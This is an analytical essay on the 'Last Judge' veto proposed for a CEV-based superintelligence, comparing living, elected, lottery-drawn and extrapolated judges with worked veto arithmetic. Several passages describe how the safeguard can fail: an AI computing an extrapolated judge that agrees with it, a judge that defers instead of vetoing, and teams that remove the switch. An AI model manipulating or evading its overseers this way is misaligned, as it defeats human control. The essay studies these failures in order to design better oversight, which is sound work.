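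Elsewhere in the same essay, Yudkowsky distrusted choosing people for their virtue. A correspondent had suggested that a wiser minority might have a better volition than everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that if programmers put their own criteria of "wisdom" and "kindness" into a search for leaders, they are "taking over the world by proxy." Programmers who pick a judge for tolerance are also applying their own criteria. They gain much less by doing so, because the judge can only stop the launch, but a team that wants approval can still choose the candidate most likely to give it.

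### Insiders and outsiders

The essay's candidates are a single programmer, a vote of the programming team, and a delegate. A programmer knows where such systems tend to fail and would think to ask whether the population figures include artificial persons. But people who work on a project usually believe in its aim. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg imagines Steve, a project member whose idealised self holds the veto. Steve doesn't see what is wrong with the AI's aim, because if he had, he wouldn't have joined. Giving the living Steve a veto too doesn't help, since he misses the same flaw.

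This argument is weaker when the judge sees a preview. Steve joined after hearing the project's aim, but seeing its consequences may change his mind. Some people also join projects for the salary, or because they hope to make a dangerous project safer. The argument is strongest when Steve's mistake also affects how he interprets the preview. If he believes no machine can suffer, he will approve a future full of suffering machines.

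A team vote would reduce the effect of one member's quirks, but nobody who rejected the aim would have a vote. Every voter would also have seen the outcome, and the team members are the people best able to rewrite the code if they dislike it.

A project that wants an independent judge could ask someone who left because they disagreed with its aim, or someone who refused to join. That person may be too eager to prove the project wrong. An outsider with no opinion would need months of teaching to understand the preview, and if the project's own staff did the teaching, they might pass on their blind spots.

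### Elected judges

Voters could choose the judge, which would answer the complaint that nobody authorised a handful of programmers to decide. Yudkowsky was hostile to such ideas a year before he proposed CEV. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), a message to the SL4 mailing list, he wrote that democracy has no divine right and does not make anyone infallible, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who argued with the Singularity Institute for years, complained in *SIAI critique* of its "contempt for the democratic process" and gave one of Yudkowsky's messages as an example.

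It is fair to ask a judge for humility, but Yudkowsky gives no reason to think that programmers have more of it than legislators. In 2004 he objected to direct voting because people's decisions don't match their volitions, though he expected it to replace CEV once people had grown enough. Electing a judge before launch would rely on those same decisions. A candidate could win by promising to veto any future without private property, and the voters would then have settled the verdict before anyone saw a preview. No election has ever covered the whole world, so most of the people affected would probably have no vote.

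Drawing lots would avoid campaigns and give everyone in the pool an equal chance, but the judge would probably know little about AI and might be cruel. If one adult in a hundred would gladly approve a hell for other people, there is a 1 percent chance of drawing such a person. The project could screen candidates with a test, but its staff would then again be deciding who is fit to judge.

| Judge | Knowledge | Independence from the team | Main temptation | Claim to legitimacy |
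|---|---|---|---|---|
| One programmer | High | Low | To see the work succeed | Weak |
| Vote of the team | High | Low | To see the work succeed, or to rewrite it | Weak |
| Delegate the team picks | Varies | Low if they pick a friend | To please the team | Weak |
| Outside critic | Moderate | High | To prove the project wrong | Moderate |
| Elected judge | Usually low | High | To keep promises to voters | Strong among those who could vote |
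| Judge drawn by lot | Usually low | Highest | Private interests | An equal chance for everyone in the pool |

No candidate does well on every criterion. Someone chosen by lottery and then trained for a year by several rival groups might come closest, since the project would control neither the choice nor the training.

### A rule you would give your enemies

The team still has to choose among these rules, and will be tempted to choose the one that favours people like its own members. Yudkowsky's example of al-Qaeda programmers who fear their own mistakes offers a test for this bias. One programmer suggests imagining an atheistic American Jew who is writing a superintelligence, and asking what advice would stop even him from ruining the future of Islam. A colleague proposes telling him to study the Qur'an and implement it, but another points out that he would never take that advice. They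 need advice that he could accept because he would want them to follow it too.

Under the rule "choose a wise and good person", Al-Qaeda's programmers would pick one of their own scholars, and Yudkowsky would presumably pick someone who shares his outlook. "Let the project's leader decide" fails for the same reason. "Choose someone your worst enemies would accept" is better, though there may be no such person. "Draw lots among all living adults" leaves neither side any room to favour itself if both accept the pool, but Al-Qaeda might want to draw only from believers. A reader commenting on Arbital lists several ways to weight people in CEV, such as equally or by their present influence, and argues that none of them is an obvious point of agreement. The pool for a lottery raises the same dispute.

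The test also affects what the judge should see. Yudkowsky wanted safeguards around al-Qaeda's judge that would leave the programmers still thinking of Islam triumphant, and he sternly warns them against checking that humanity followed the way of Islam. If the same advice applies to everyone, a preview should not show which religion or political system wins. It should still report whether anyone was forced to give up a religion, because coercion would concern judges on both sides.

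A devout judge may object that a world without faith is a catastrophe, and that hiding the lack of faith from him would trick him into wrongly approving that world. But he presumably would not want an atheist judge to veto a devout future for the same kind of reason, so each side gives up one reason for a veto in exchange for the other doing the same. Neither can be sure that this arrangement is good, because one of them may be right about religion.

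*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, a later essay about AI safety researchers, expresses the hope that it shouldn't matter who does the job if they do it correctly. A project could check whether this holds for its judge by showing the same practice previews to candidates from opposed backgrounds. If devout and atheist candidates nearly always agree, the choice between them hardly matters, but if they often disagree, the team's choice of judge can decide the verdict.

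All this assumes a team that wants to be fair. Yudkowsky expected that real al-Qaeda programmers would only cover the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, and no rule about judges would change that. The team also may not get to choose the judge. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard predicted that if the institute built a true AI first, the US government would take over and threaten its staff with prison if they continued or publicised their work. He said this had happened to George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Officials who seized the project would presumably appoint their own judge. A rule that works whoever applies it would then be more useful, but only if the officials agreed to use it.

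### Panels

Several judges could catch a mistake that one would make, but how much they help depends on how many vetoes it takes to stop the launch. Suppose each of five judges vetoes 20 percent of good futures and approves 10 percent of bad ones, and their errors are independent.

Suppose five judges decide independently, and each approves a good future 80 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent of the time. If any one of them can stop the launch, the panel approves only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent of good futures and stops the other 67 percent. It approves a bad future 0.1⁵ of the time, or once in 100,000. If stopping the launch takes three vetoes, the panel stops 5.8 percent of good futures and approves 0.9 percent of bad ones, compared with 20 percent and 10 percent for a single judge.

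Letting any one judge stop the launch is rarely the best rule on these figures, even though it seems cautious. Suppose again that half of the designs are good. If a wrongful approval loses 930 points, a panel that needs three vetoes to stop a launch loses 6 points per design on average through its mistakes, while a panel that needs only one loses 23.5. Needing only one veto becomes the best rule when a wrongful approval loses more than about 64,000 points, which means a hell about 640 times as bad as a good future is good.

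These results hold only if the judges' errors are independent, which they wouldn't be. All five would read a report from the same oracle, so a report that left out the victims would mislead all of them. An argument that persuades one judge may also persuade the other four. The judges would also live in the same century, so they would probably recoil from some of the same harmless customs and overlook some of the same wrongs.

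Suppose each judge is as accurate as before, but the judges share some of their mistakes. In 8 percent of bad futures, the preview hides the flaw from every judge, and 10 percent of good futures horrify every judge. The judges make their remaining mistakes independently.

| Rule | Good futures stopped, independent errors | Bad futures approved, independent errors | Good futures stopped, shared errors | Bad futures approved, shared errors |
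|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Five judges, one veto stops | 67% | 0.001% | 50% | 8% |
| Five judges, two vetoes stop | 26% | 0.05% | 19% | 8% |
| Five judges, three vetoes stop | 5.8% | 0.9% | 11% | 8% |

When judges share errors, a panel that needs only one veto stops half of the good futures and still approves 8 percent of the bad ones. Adding fifty judges wouldn't lower the 8 percent, but giving each judge a report from a different oracle could, if separate teams had built the oracles. Judges from different cultures would help more with shared horror than with shared blindness, because there may be wrongs that every living culture overlooks.

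The table also leaves out differences between the judges, which are the best argument for letting one person stop the launch. Suppose a panel of five Americans in 1800, one of them enslaved, previews a future that keeps slavery. Four might see nothing wrong. The enslaved judge could stop the launch if one veto were enough, but not if three were required. A one-veto rule would also let a slaveholder on the panel stop a future that ends slavery. A possible compromise is to let one judge stop the launch only by pointing to something specific in the preview, such as people trying to escape, which the others then check. Under any of these rules, the programmers should hear only the result. The number of vetoes can be anything from zero to five, so announcing it would give them up to log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits instead of one.

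### One person's veto over everyone

Whoever is chosen as judge, billions of other people will have no veto. Cederborg's Bill, an ordinary person with no special connection to the project, has no reason to expect Steve's veto to protect him. Steve might happen to dislike the same futures, but he may not notice or care if the AI's aim threatens Bill in particular. It also seems unfair for one person to hold such power over everyone's future, especially someone from inside the project.

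The standard reply, which Yudkowsky gave to the correspondent who worried about inalienable rights, is that the judge can only veto. Removing the judge wouldn't give Bill any more say. The programmers could still decline to launch, or launch without a check.

This reply works if the alternative is a launch that nobody reviews. It is weaker if the alternative is a launch that needs wider consent, such as through a vote in every country, because the judge's approval would then replace everyone else's agreement and bind them permanently. In that case, Bill has more reason to object to the judge's power to approve than to the veto.

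One response would be to give more people a veto. The reader on Arbital suggests that if the purpose of fairness is to avoid conflict, each person should have enough influence to have no incentive to defect. For a panel, that might mean a judge for every government strong enough to attack the project. But a government could then demand territory or money today in exchange for its judge's approval, without asking for any change to the future. Each additional judge with a veto would create another opportunity for such demands. A single judge avoids this problem, and so does a panel drawn by lot shortly before the verdict, since nobody would know in advance whom to bribe or threaten.

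## Handing the veto to an extrapolated mind

Even the people on a panel drawn by lot learn about the future from a summary, and may be too horrified or too easily persuaded to judge it well. What they learn could also tempt them afterwards. An extrapolated judge, an idealised version of one or more people that the AI computes, seems to avoid these problems.

A mind that knows everything the AI knows could examine the whole prediction, including any beings that an oracle's summary would have left out because the oracle mistook them for tools. It could think about a strange custom for the equivalent of centuries before reacting. Because it exists only inside the computation, no living person learns what the future holds. On Arbital, Yudkowsky presents this kind of judge as a way for a project's sponsors to avoid both taking over the world and the moral hazard of peeking at the outcome.

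A superhuman extrapolated judge would presumably be harder to fool than a human volunteer, but it protects less against persuasion than it seems to, because the AI being judged also computes the judge. A manipulative AI would have to persuade a living judge, but it could simply compute an extrapolated one that agrees with it. This veto can work only if the AI honestly runs the procedure its makers wrote, so it mainly checks whether they wrote the right one.

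### Selfish majorities

Yudkowsky designed his scheme for a case in which 90 percent of extrapolated humanity would choose a slave-owning future. He stipulates that the extrapolation is sound, so a better procedure would give the same answer. In this case the majority really are "selfish bastards", as he puts it, and the project's sponsors belong to the appalled minority.

Yudkowsky argues that the sponsors' normally good reasons for letting everyone shape the future all fail here. Being fair to the 90 percent would mean being unfair to the artificial people they would hurt. Overruling the majority wouldn't betray supporters, because in this scenario the majority never supported the project. The sponsors can't defer to CEV as wiser than they are, since even their wiser selves would reject its answer. Nor can they rely on CEV's usual protection for minorities. Yudkowsky expects that under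 CEV a few people who care strongly about animals would normally prevail over many who care little, but this majority enjoys being "God-Emperors" too much to give way.

### The two votes

His answer is to let an idealised version of the project's contributors vote on the result:

1. The AI extrapolates the volitions of everyone on Earth as though nobody were going to check the result.
2. It extrapolates the volitions of the contributors alone, giving more weight to those who contributed more.
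3. The extrapolated contributors vote yes or no on everyone's CEV. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out.
4. If they vote no, the AI computes a fallback. It starts again with all living humans but leaves out any decision process that, given unchecked power, would not bother to extrapolate other people's volitions or care about their welfare.
5. The contributors vote on the fallback. If they vote yes, the AI carries it out.
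6. If they vote no again, the AI shuts down safely, and the living contributors think again or follow a plan they agreed on earlier.

The process can end in three ways, so the contributors have at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence.

Yudkowsky chose the fallback because anyone who objects to it undermines their own objection. Suppose Alice, who contributed nothing, insists that the AI include the version of her that would trample on everyone else if it could. The contributors can reply that if it's acceptable to act without regard for others, they may exclude that version without regard for Alice. They can also answer "Our own power may not be used against us" to anyone who says fairness obliges them to run the fallback even if they hate it.

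The scheme protects artificial persons only if the contributors care about them. If the contributors are as selfish as the majority, they will vote yes at step 3. If they are more selfish than the majority, they might reject a kind future twice, but then the AI shuts down and they still don't get slaves.

It is also unclear how to measure a contribution. Yudkowsky suggests combining what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did relative to what they could have done. A billionaire who paid for the whole project might dominate the vote on the first measure but have less weight on the last than a volunteer who gave up every weekend.

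### Deleting the thought of the check

The AI has to extrapolate everyone as though nobody could veto the result, because the extrapolated voters could otherwise adjust their choices to the veto. Suppose the selfish majority knows that the contributors will reject any future in which more than one artificial person in a thousand suffers. The majority could ask for a future in which exactly one in a thousand does. The contributors would then have shaped the future without ever voting no, and the majority would have gotten as much cruelty as the contributors would allow.

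Yudkowsky puts this in terms of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding what every copy and prediction of itself will do. An extrapolated person who reasons this way knows that their answer will affect the real world, even if they are only a prediction. The AI therefore removes any worry about the check.

Because of the deletion, the contributors see what the majority wants when it isn't trying to please anyone, and they may reject it. If they also reject the fallback, the AI shuts down, even though both groups might have preferred a compromise.

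It may also be hard to delete only the worry about this particular check. Some people behave well partly because others might find out, and some partly because they believe God sees everything they do. If the AI accidentally deleted those thoughts too, it could remove much of these people's conscience, and it would then report a selfish majority that it had created.

Because the contributors are judging only whether a future is tolerable, Yudkowsky would also remove any thought that the fallback, or a redesign after a shutdown, might be better. Suppose that, on the scale where a good future is worth 100, everyone's CEV is worth 40 to them and the fallback is worth 90. Contributors who thought strategically would reject everyone's CEV to get the fallback, as they would whenever they preferred the narrower group's wishes. With that thought removed, they accept everyone's CEV.

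The same deletion can cause a wrongful veto. If the contributors find a future worth 5 intolerable, they'll reject it even if shutting down would let careless builders cause extinction, worth 0. This vote deliberately leaves out the comparison between launching and stopping that a living judge makes under the approval rule.

### Whose mind holds the switch

In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg calls a safeguard of this type an Extrapolated Person with an Off switch. He chose the name as a reminder that the designers give the switch to whatever mind their procedure produces from Steve, the person they start from, and not to Steve himself.

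Cederborg thinks no mapping from a person to an idealised mind is the objectively correct one, so it matters how much the choice of mapping changes the verdict. In one of his examples, believers have two holy laws. Under one, any world reached by negotiating with heretics is an abomination. The other requires believers to do everything they can to have their children brought up in the right religion. The laws conflict when negotiation is the only way to protect the children's upbringing. One mapping might produce a mind that negotiates and another a mind that refuses, and in the example this difference decides which religion controls the universe.

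The argument doesn't show that all mappings are equally good. There is no objectively correct summary of a novel either, but a summary of a different novel is clearly wrong. The designers could run twenty reasonable procedures on Steve and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts differed, the answer would depend on the designers' arbitrary choices, and they could treat the disagreement as a no. Agreement would be reassuring only if the procedures didn't all share the same mistake.

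Cederborg makes a similar point about how far to extrapolate. If the AI extrapolates Steve only a little, he may still not understand what is wrong with the project's aim. If it extrapolates him much further, any mistakes in the procedure have more effect, and he may turn into a mind whose opinions the living Steve couldn't follow. So if an extrapolated Steve fails to see a problem, the designers can't conclude that they stopped too soon, because he might be able to see it only by becoming someone else.

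### The judge who would not interfere

In Cederborg's main example, the designers are wrong about what sort of thing a human mind is. They apply their procedure to Steve, but it produces something that depends on the details of his neurons and yet differs from him in an important way. Cederborg calls this an Extrapolated Thing. It is intelligent and knows exactly what happened, including that it did not come from a human, and this makes it very uncomfortable about interfering with anything humans have started. It dislikes the AI's aim but dislikes overruling humans more, so it approves.

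Nobody else stops the launch either, because the living Steve sees nothing wrong with the aim or the procedure, and the AI's goal is set by the flawed definitions. In the thought experiment, the AI then uses enormous resources to hurt Steve as much as it can.

This is one invented quirk out of many possible ones, and a mistaken procedure might just as easily produce a mind that vetoes everything. But programmers will look for a fault in a judge that rejects every design, whereas if the judge approves everything, they will launch the first design they show it and never learn of the fault. So even if both errors are equally common at first, most of those remaining at launch will be errors of approval.

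Before the real decision, the designers could test the extrapolated judge with a plan they know to be terrible, such as filling the solar system with paperclips. This would catch the crudest cases, in which the mind approves anything humans propose. But a mind as intelligent as the one Cederborg describes might realise that the testers want it to say no, and defer to them on that too. A living judge with a preview is a better defence, since Steve didn't need to understand the flaw in advance to be appalled by a picture of its results.

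### The mind that approves of its own making

Designers might try to exclude impostors by requiring the extrapolated judge to endorse the procedure that produced it. The requirement sounds sensible, and it resembles the 2004 essay's description of CEV as our wishes "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted."

Cederborg's objection involves a mind called Dave, who approves of applying a procedure to someone if and only if the result is Dave. The requirement therefore strongly favours minds like Dave. Steve might well dislike such minds, and any faithful extrapolation of him might reject every procedure that favours them. That rejection would disqualify all the faithful versions, so Dave could end up representing Steve precisely because Steve dislikes minds like Dave. The living Steve wouldn't object because he doesn't understand the problem. Asking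 what a better-informed Steve would say is circular, since the dispute is about how to produce such a Steve.

The damage the requirement does depends on how readily the faithful versions of Steve endorse the procedures that made them. Suppose designers consider 1,000 variants of a procedure, of which 900 produce a recognisable Steve and 100 produce some other mind. Half of the other minds endorse the variant that made them. If only 1 percent of the Steves do, the requirement leaves 9 Steves and 50 others, and the chance that a randomly chosen remaining mind is Steve falls from 90 percent to 15 percent. If 60 percent of the Steves endorse their variant, it leaves 540 Steves and 50 others, and the chance rises slightly, to 92 percent.

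Cederborg's argument therefore works best for people who set very high standards for how anyone may idealise them. Most people accept imperfect procedures, such as trials and elections, so the second case may be more typical. But the people most likely to spot a flaw in an extrapolation procedure are also among the least likely to endorse it, and a project would most want them as judges.

### The same mistake twice

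The extrapolated judge may also share a mistaken assumption with the system it judges. Suppose the designers regard love for particular people as a bias, and their procedure for computing humanity's volition removes it. The resulting future contains no special bond between parents and their children. If the designers remove the same "bias" from the judge, it will understand this future perfectly and see nothing missing.

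Cederborg points out that the problem can arise even if the two procedures differ, since both can rest on the same unexamined assumption. Requiring the judge to endorse its own creation makes this worse, because a mind that understood the mistake would have to condemn both procedures. The requirement would therefore exclude the minds that could have caught the mistake.

Arbital's scheme seems especially exposed to this. The contributors' vote can reveal, as Yudkowsky intended, that humanity's wishes differ from the contributors' own. But the AI extrapolates both groups, and if it makes the same mistake with both, they may agree. Having a rival team write the judge's procedure would reduce the risk but wouldn't remove assumptions shared by everyone in the field. A living judge who saw children growing up without parents, by contrast, would probably notice the problem.

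Cederborg argues that designers shouldn't rely on such a switch instead of working out what an AI should aim at, partly because it may give them a false sense of security. He says explicitly that this isn't an argument against having one.

Cederborg thinks the switch could leave some people worse off. Bill, who has no connection to the project, benefits if the switch stops a technical failure. But this also helps the designers succeed, and they may succeed at something terrible for Bill. Cederborg thinks the switch is more likely to be good for Bill if the AI's aim gives Bill real influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts. Otherwise, the AI might adopt a fanatic's wish to see Bill punished.

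An example with invented numbers shows how a working switch can do harm. Suppose that out of 100 designs, 20 lead to a good future, worth 100, and 72 fail technically and cause extinction, worth 0. The other 8 succeed at a bad aim and produce a hell, worth −900. The judge catches every technical failure but none of the bad aims, because it shares the assumption behind them. Without a judge, the average launch is worth −52. If the team has one try with a judge, and stopping after a veto is worth 30, the average rises to about −30. But if the team keeps trying until the judge approves a design, 20 launches in every 28 are good and 8 are hells, and the average falls to −186. It falls because the judge removes only the extinctions, which are less bad than the hells, so hells become a larger share of the outcomes.

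### Does an ideal adviser speak for anyone?

Philosophers discussed idealised selves long before anyone proposed giving one a veto. One common view is that what is good for people is whatever their fully informed selves would want them to want. The philosopher Connie Rosati calls these accounts ideal adviser theories. An extrapolated judge is an adviser who can only answer yes or no, and whose answer is binding.

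The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone should consult an idealised self at all. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the watch is supposed to show the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If nothing is good apart from what people want, he argues, a better-informed self has nothing to be more accurate about. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a better-informed self understands more accurately what the options would be like. Someone testing which ice cream a person likes best might change the order of the flavours and cleanse the person's palate between them. This helps the person taste each flavour properly, without assuming that any flavour is the correct one to prefer.

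Sobel's reply suggests a modest way to build a judge. The designers could improve Steve's grasp of what the predicted future would be like for those living in it, and leave his values alone as far as possible. Their standard for success would be how the living Steve would react if he really understood, though this wouldn't settle exactly what to do when understanding changes his values.

Fifteen years earlier, Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had raised objections to ideal advisers himself. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author applied four of them to the extrapolation of a single person. The objections also bear on an extrapolated judge:

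- **Too many voices.** A person's outlook changes over time, so extrapolating Steve at 25 and at 60 may produce judges who disagree.
- **Lives that only experience can teach.** An adviser may need to live a life in order to judge it, but living one life can make it impossible to judge another fairly. One solution is for the adviser to live each life in turn, forgetting the others, and then recover all the memories. The adviser who remembers everything may then see those lives very differently from the people who lived them.
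- **Madness.** Recovering so many memories might drive the adviser insane.
- **Better off dead.** An adviser used to perfection might look at an ordinary human life as we would look at our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

The last objection is the most alarming for a Last Judge, who might approve the end of ordinary humanity out of pity.

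The two writers answer that most of this matters less for CEV than for philosophy. An ideal adviser theory defines what is good for a person, so one clear counterexample can refute it. CEV only needs to find out what people value accurately enough to produce a good place to live. A judge who only has to recognise horrors needs even less accuracy. To settle disagreements between Steves, they propose a parliament of versions of him from different times and paths of development, who vote and trade with one another. A judge's parliament wouldn't need to trade, since it has only one question to settle. They admit that if most of the lives Steve could lead would drive him mad, choosing members at random could mean that most of the voters are mad.

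Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the "better off dead" judgement probably comes from a human habit of measuring everything against what one already has and feeling losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. This habit produces inconsistent choices, so a sound extrapolation would have to replace it anyway. A mind that lacked the habit but understood the original person would see that modest improvements to an ordinary life bring that person great joy.

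Yudkowsky also doubted that a judge must live a life to assess it. Someone addicted to heroin thinks heroin is a wonderful idea, and Yudkowsky wouldn't want his extrapolated self to treat the strength of that craving as a reason to give him heroin. He conceded that this leaves the problem of how to build a mind that cares about people's experiences without simply adopting their desires.

### A stranger's approval

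According to Norlin's (1995) review of a paper by Rosati, Rosati doubts that an ideal adviser would care about the same things as the person being advised. Her example is someone who freely points out her friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel, and may then want her to stop. If she has no empathy herself, this may move her no more than an imaginary self who loves chocolate would move someone who hates it.

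Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. She argues that an adviser able to appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity would be too changeable to have a stable personality that could prefer either. Norlin thinks she shows only that such a person is hard to imagine. He adds that she might accept a more limited adviser, who knows everything the actual person is capable of knowing. A judge of this kind would be recognisably Steve but might understand a transformed world no better than the living Steve does.

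Shemmer (2011) reports in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that Rosati considers the complaint that the informed self is "not really her" but doesn't think it settles the matter. The informed self can still have authority if its standpoint answers the concerns that made the person seek advice. Beaulieu (1997) similarly defends full information, arguing that a person's ideals about who to become are already part of what motivates her. This argument fits Fred, whose hope of outgrowing his hatred belongs to him as much as the hatred does, but it helps less when the extrapolated judge has ideals the living person never had.

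Shemmer's own example is a man whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion. The information allows the conversion but doesn't require it. The converted self wants the actual man to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for him to do so for that reason alone. Shemmer proposes that an informed self should give only advice that it could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust, because any other advice would be an imposition.

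A one-bit verdict comes with no justification, so on Shemmer's standard an extrapolated judge's no deserves more deference than its yes. The programmers were never obliged to launch, so they don't need reasons to stop. But a yes would bind everyone permanently, and nobody could tell whether it came from deeper understanding or from a conversion that the facts didn't require.

### What each judge would catch

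The living judge in the comparison has an honest preview. The extrapolated judge can examine the whole prediction.

| Problem | Living judge | Extrapolated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips and no people | Catches it | Catches it, unless the same failure has corrupted the judge |
| A cruelty that the preview leaves out | Misses it | Probably catches it |
| A cruelty that people today consider normal | Probably misses it | May catch it |
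| A strange but good future | May wrongly veto it | More likely to approve it |
| A mistake in how the AI extrapolates people | Catches it if the results look wrong | May share it |
| An AI that manipulates its judge | May give in to persuasion | Useless if the AI controls the computation |

The living judge fails mostly from ignorance, and the extrapolated judge from its dependence on the procedure that made it. Because the causes differ, requiring both to approve should stop many bad futures that one judge alone would let through. The extrapolated judge could go first, so that the living judge looks only at futures the first has approved. If the programmers hear only the combined verdict, they can't tell which judge keeps refusing, so a team in a hurry would find it harder to blame the extrapolated judge and disable it.

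A second veto would not save good futures that the living judge rejects out of shock. The designers could tell him that a wiser version of himself has already approved the future, which might calm him but might also make him stop looking for reasons to reject it.

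## What the safeguard says about the designers' confidence

Designers who ask for a judge, living or extrapolated, admit that their machine might be wrong. Yudkowsky expected any sensible team to admit this, but thought the admission was worth little by itself. In the 2004 essay he makes fun of people who treat "everyone makes mistakes" as a lesson in humility. They admit they are fallible and then carry on as planned, instead of devising safeguards and ways to recover.

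### The trust rule

Under his trust rule, you should rely on nothing until you see it work better than you do, which means comparing performance on a particular job. To test whether the AI is ready to check its own design, the programmers could plant 100 errors in old designs. If the programmers find 60 and the AI finds 95, the rule would let them rely on the AI for that job, at least for the kinds of error that programmers know how to plant.

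Elsewhere in the essay, Yudkowsky says he won't trust a design until he sees that it works, and then "only to the extent I see that it works." A team that has watched an AI correctly predict what people think after a month of study has good reason to trust its short extrapolations and much less reason to trust its long ones. No trial before launch can cover the AI's whole job, because that job is to shape the future. An accurate preview of that future comes closest, which is the best argument for having somebody look at one.

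The rule is consistent with keeping a weaker checker after the AI has proved reliable. Suppose the AI misses 5 bad designs in 100 and a human judge misses 40. If their errors are unrelated, only 2 bad designs get past both. The judge is much worse than the AI but still catches 3 of the 5 that the AI missed. The judge also wrongly vetoes some good designs.

Yudkowsky thought a finished theory of safe AI should determine whether the project needs a judge. On this view, including one is little evidence of how confident the designers feel. Engineers similarly load-test a bridge because their theory of bridges requires it, and would do so even if they had no doubts.

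### One judge, two jobs

Yudkowsky gives the judge a different job in his reply to the correspondent who feared an overbearing majority. The essay's example is an 80 percent bloc that votes to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, or to make sure that they grow up selfish too. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility and concedes that the system could in theory do "arbitrarily awful things," but the Last Judge has to approve first.

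Yudkowsky introduced the judge out of worry that the machine might not do what its makers planned. In the correspondent's case, the machine works perfectly, but what people want is the problem. A theory of safe AI might prove that the code faithfully computes humanity's volition, but it could hardly prove that the volition is tolerable, which is a moral question. If the programmers concluded from the finished theory that no judge was necessary, the correspondent would lose his protection against an intolerable volition, even though the code was proven correct.

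The judge is a backup against some failures and the main protection against others. A design that would produce paperclips has to get through years of testing, CEV's own exits and the AI's self-checks before it reaches the judge. A cruel wish shared by the majority would pass all of these, because the extrapolated majority would not object to a future it chose. Yudkowsky also offers his impression that most people long to be better than they are, which he himself calls "worthless reasoning", and his guess that the system's successor will contain a permanent bill of rights. But in the case the correspondent fears, the selfish majority would write that bill.

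A single human is a strange choice for this safeguard. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky tells programmers never to act without giving "some humane higher intelligence a veto," because they are not smart enough to do without one. A Last Judge reverses this by letting an ordinary person veto the higher intelligence. Arbital's later two-vote scheme relies on the extrapolated contributors, not the living judge, to stop a selfish majority.

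### Does needing a judge show that the designers aren't ready?

Whether a machine is ready to run depends on more than its design, and some arithmetic shows why. Someone who overlooks this could argue that a team that wants somebody to check the outcome first doesn't know whether its machine works, and should improve the design instead of appointing a judge.

Suppose a designer is 90 percent sure that a design is good, and the judge passes 95 percent of good designs and catches 80 percent of bad ones. Out of 1,000 such designs, 900 are good and 855 of those pass. Of the 100 bad ones, 20 pass. The probability that an approved design is good is therefore 855/875, or about 98 percent. If the judge shares the designer's blind spots and catches only 40 percent of bad designs, 60 bad ones pass, and that probability is 855/915, or about 93 percent.

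The table gives the average value of each policy on the earlier scale, where a good future is worth 100 and stopping is worth 30.

| Policy | Chance that a launched design is good | Average value if a bad future is extinction (0) | Average value if a bad future is worth −900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never launch | – | 30 | 30 |
| Launch without a judge | 90% | 90 | 0 |
| Launch if a judge who catches 80% approves | 98% | 89 | 71 |
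| Launch if a judge who catches 40% approves | 93% | 88 | 34 |

If bad futures can be hells, the designer should not launch without a judge, but should launch the same design if a good judge approves it. Needing a judge is therefore no disgrace. With the weaker judge, who catches 40 percent of bad designs, the case for launching is slim, since the result of 34 is hardly better than never launching. If that judge caught only 35 percent, the team would do better not to launch.

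A yes from the judge multiplies the odds that a design is good by the rate at which the judge passes good designs, divided by the rate at which it passes bad ones. That factor is 95/20, or 4.75, for the better judge and 95/60, or about 1.6, for the weaker one. The designer usually won't know which judge they have, because a yes looks the same from either.

The argument is stronger against the 90 percent, which is the designers' own estimate. If they are overconfident and only half of their designs are good, a design that the better judge approves has an 83 percent chance of being good, not the 98 percent they believe. For the weaker judge, the chance is 61 percent. A judge therefore adds most when the designers deserve the least trust, but can't make up for a bad estimate.

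### Does a confident designer lose anything by adding one?

People who favour the judge may answer that a team sure of its work has nothing to fear from a second opinion. This is roughly true if hells are possible. A designer who is 99 percent sure the design is good loses about 3.5 points on average by adding the better judge, because the judge wrongly vetoes one good design in twenty and each wrong veto loses 70 points. But the judge also stops 80 percent of bad designs, which gains about 7.4 points on average if a bad future is worth −900. On these figures, only a designer who is more than 99.5 percent sure does better alone.

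If extinction is the worst that can happen, the same 99 percent designer gains only about a quarter of a point from the bad launches the judge stops and still loses the 3.5. Anyone more than 87 percent sure should then launch without asking, unless a veto only delays the launch and so loses less than 70 points. Even the 90 percent designer does slightly better without the judge in that column of the table. Whether a confident team should want a judge depends much more on how bad it thinks the bad futures are than on how confident it is.

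### The seatbelt

Cederborg thinks the judge's presence might change what the designers do, a possibility the arithmetic so far leaves out. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, he compares the off switch to a seatbelt. A driver who thinks a seatbelt gives complete protection in any crash would be safer without one, though a sane driver may well be better off wearing one. If a team launches only because it trusts the switch, and the switch fails, he holds the idea of the switch directly responsible for what follows.

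Suppose a team would normally launch only designs it is 90 percent sure are good, but relaxes the standard to 70 percent because a judge will look. With the judge who catches 80 percent of bad designs, an approved design is good 92 percent of the time, so most of the judge's benefit is lost. With the judge who catches 40 percent, an approved design is good just under 80 percent of the time. The team then launches a bad future in 18 cases out of 100, compared with 10 if it had kept its original standard and had no judge.

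Cederborg describes several ways a switch can fail to protect anyone. The simplest is that its makers build it wrongly and it does not trigger. He is writing about extrapolated judges, but a living judge can fail in the same way by approving a terrible future after a misleading preview.

Reckless people may also remove the switch. Cederborg imagines a group whose aim they regard as objectively correct, and in which nobody has found a flaw, so they would see any veto as an error. He adds that the people who work out how to build such a machine may not decide what it does, so their caution may not help. A living judge is especially easy to remove, since whoever controls the launch can go ahead without asking.

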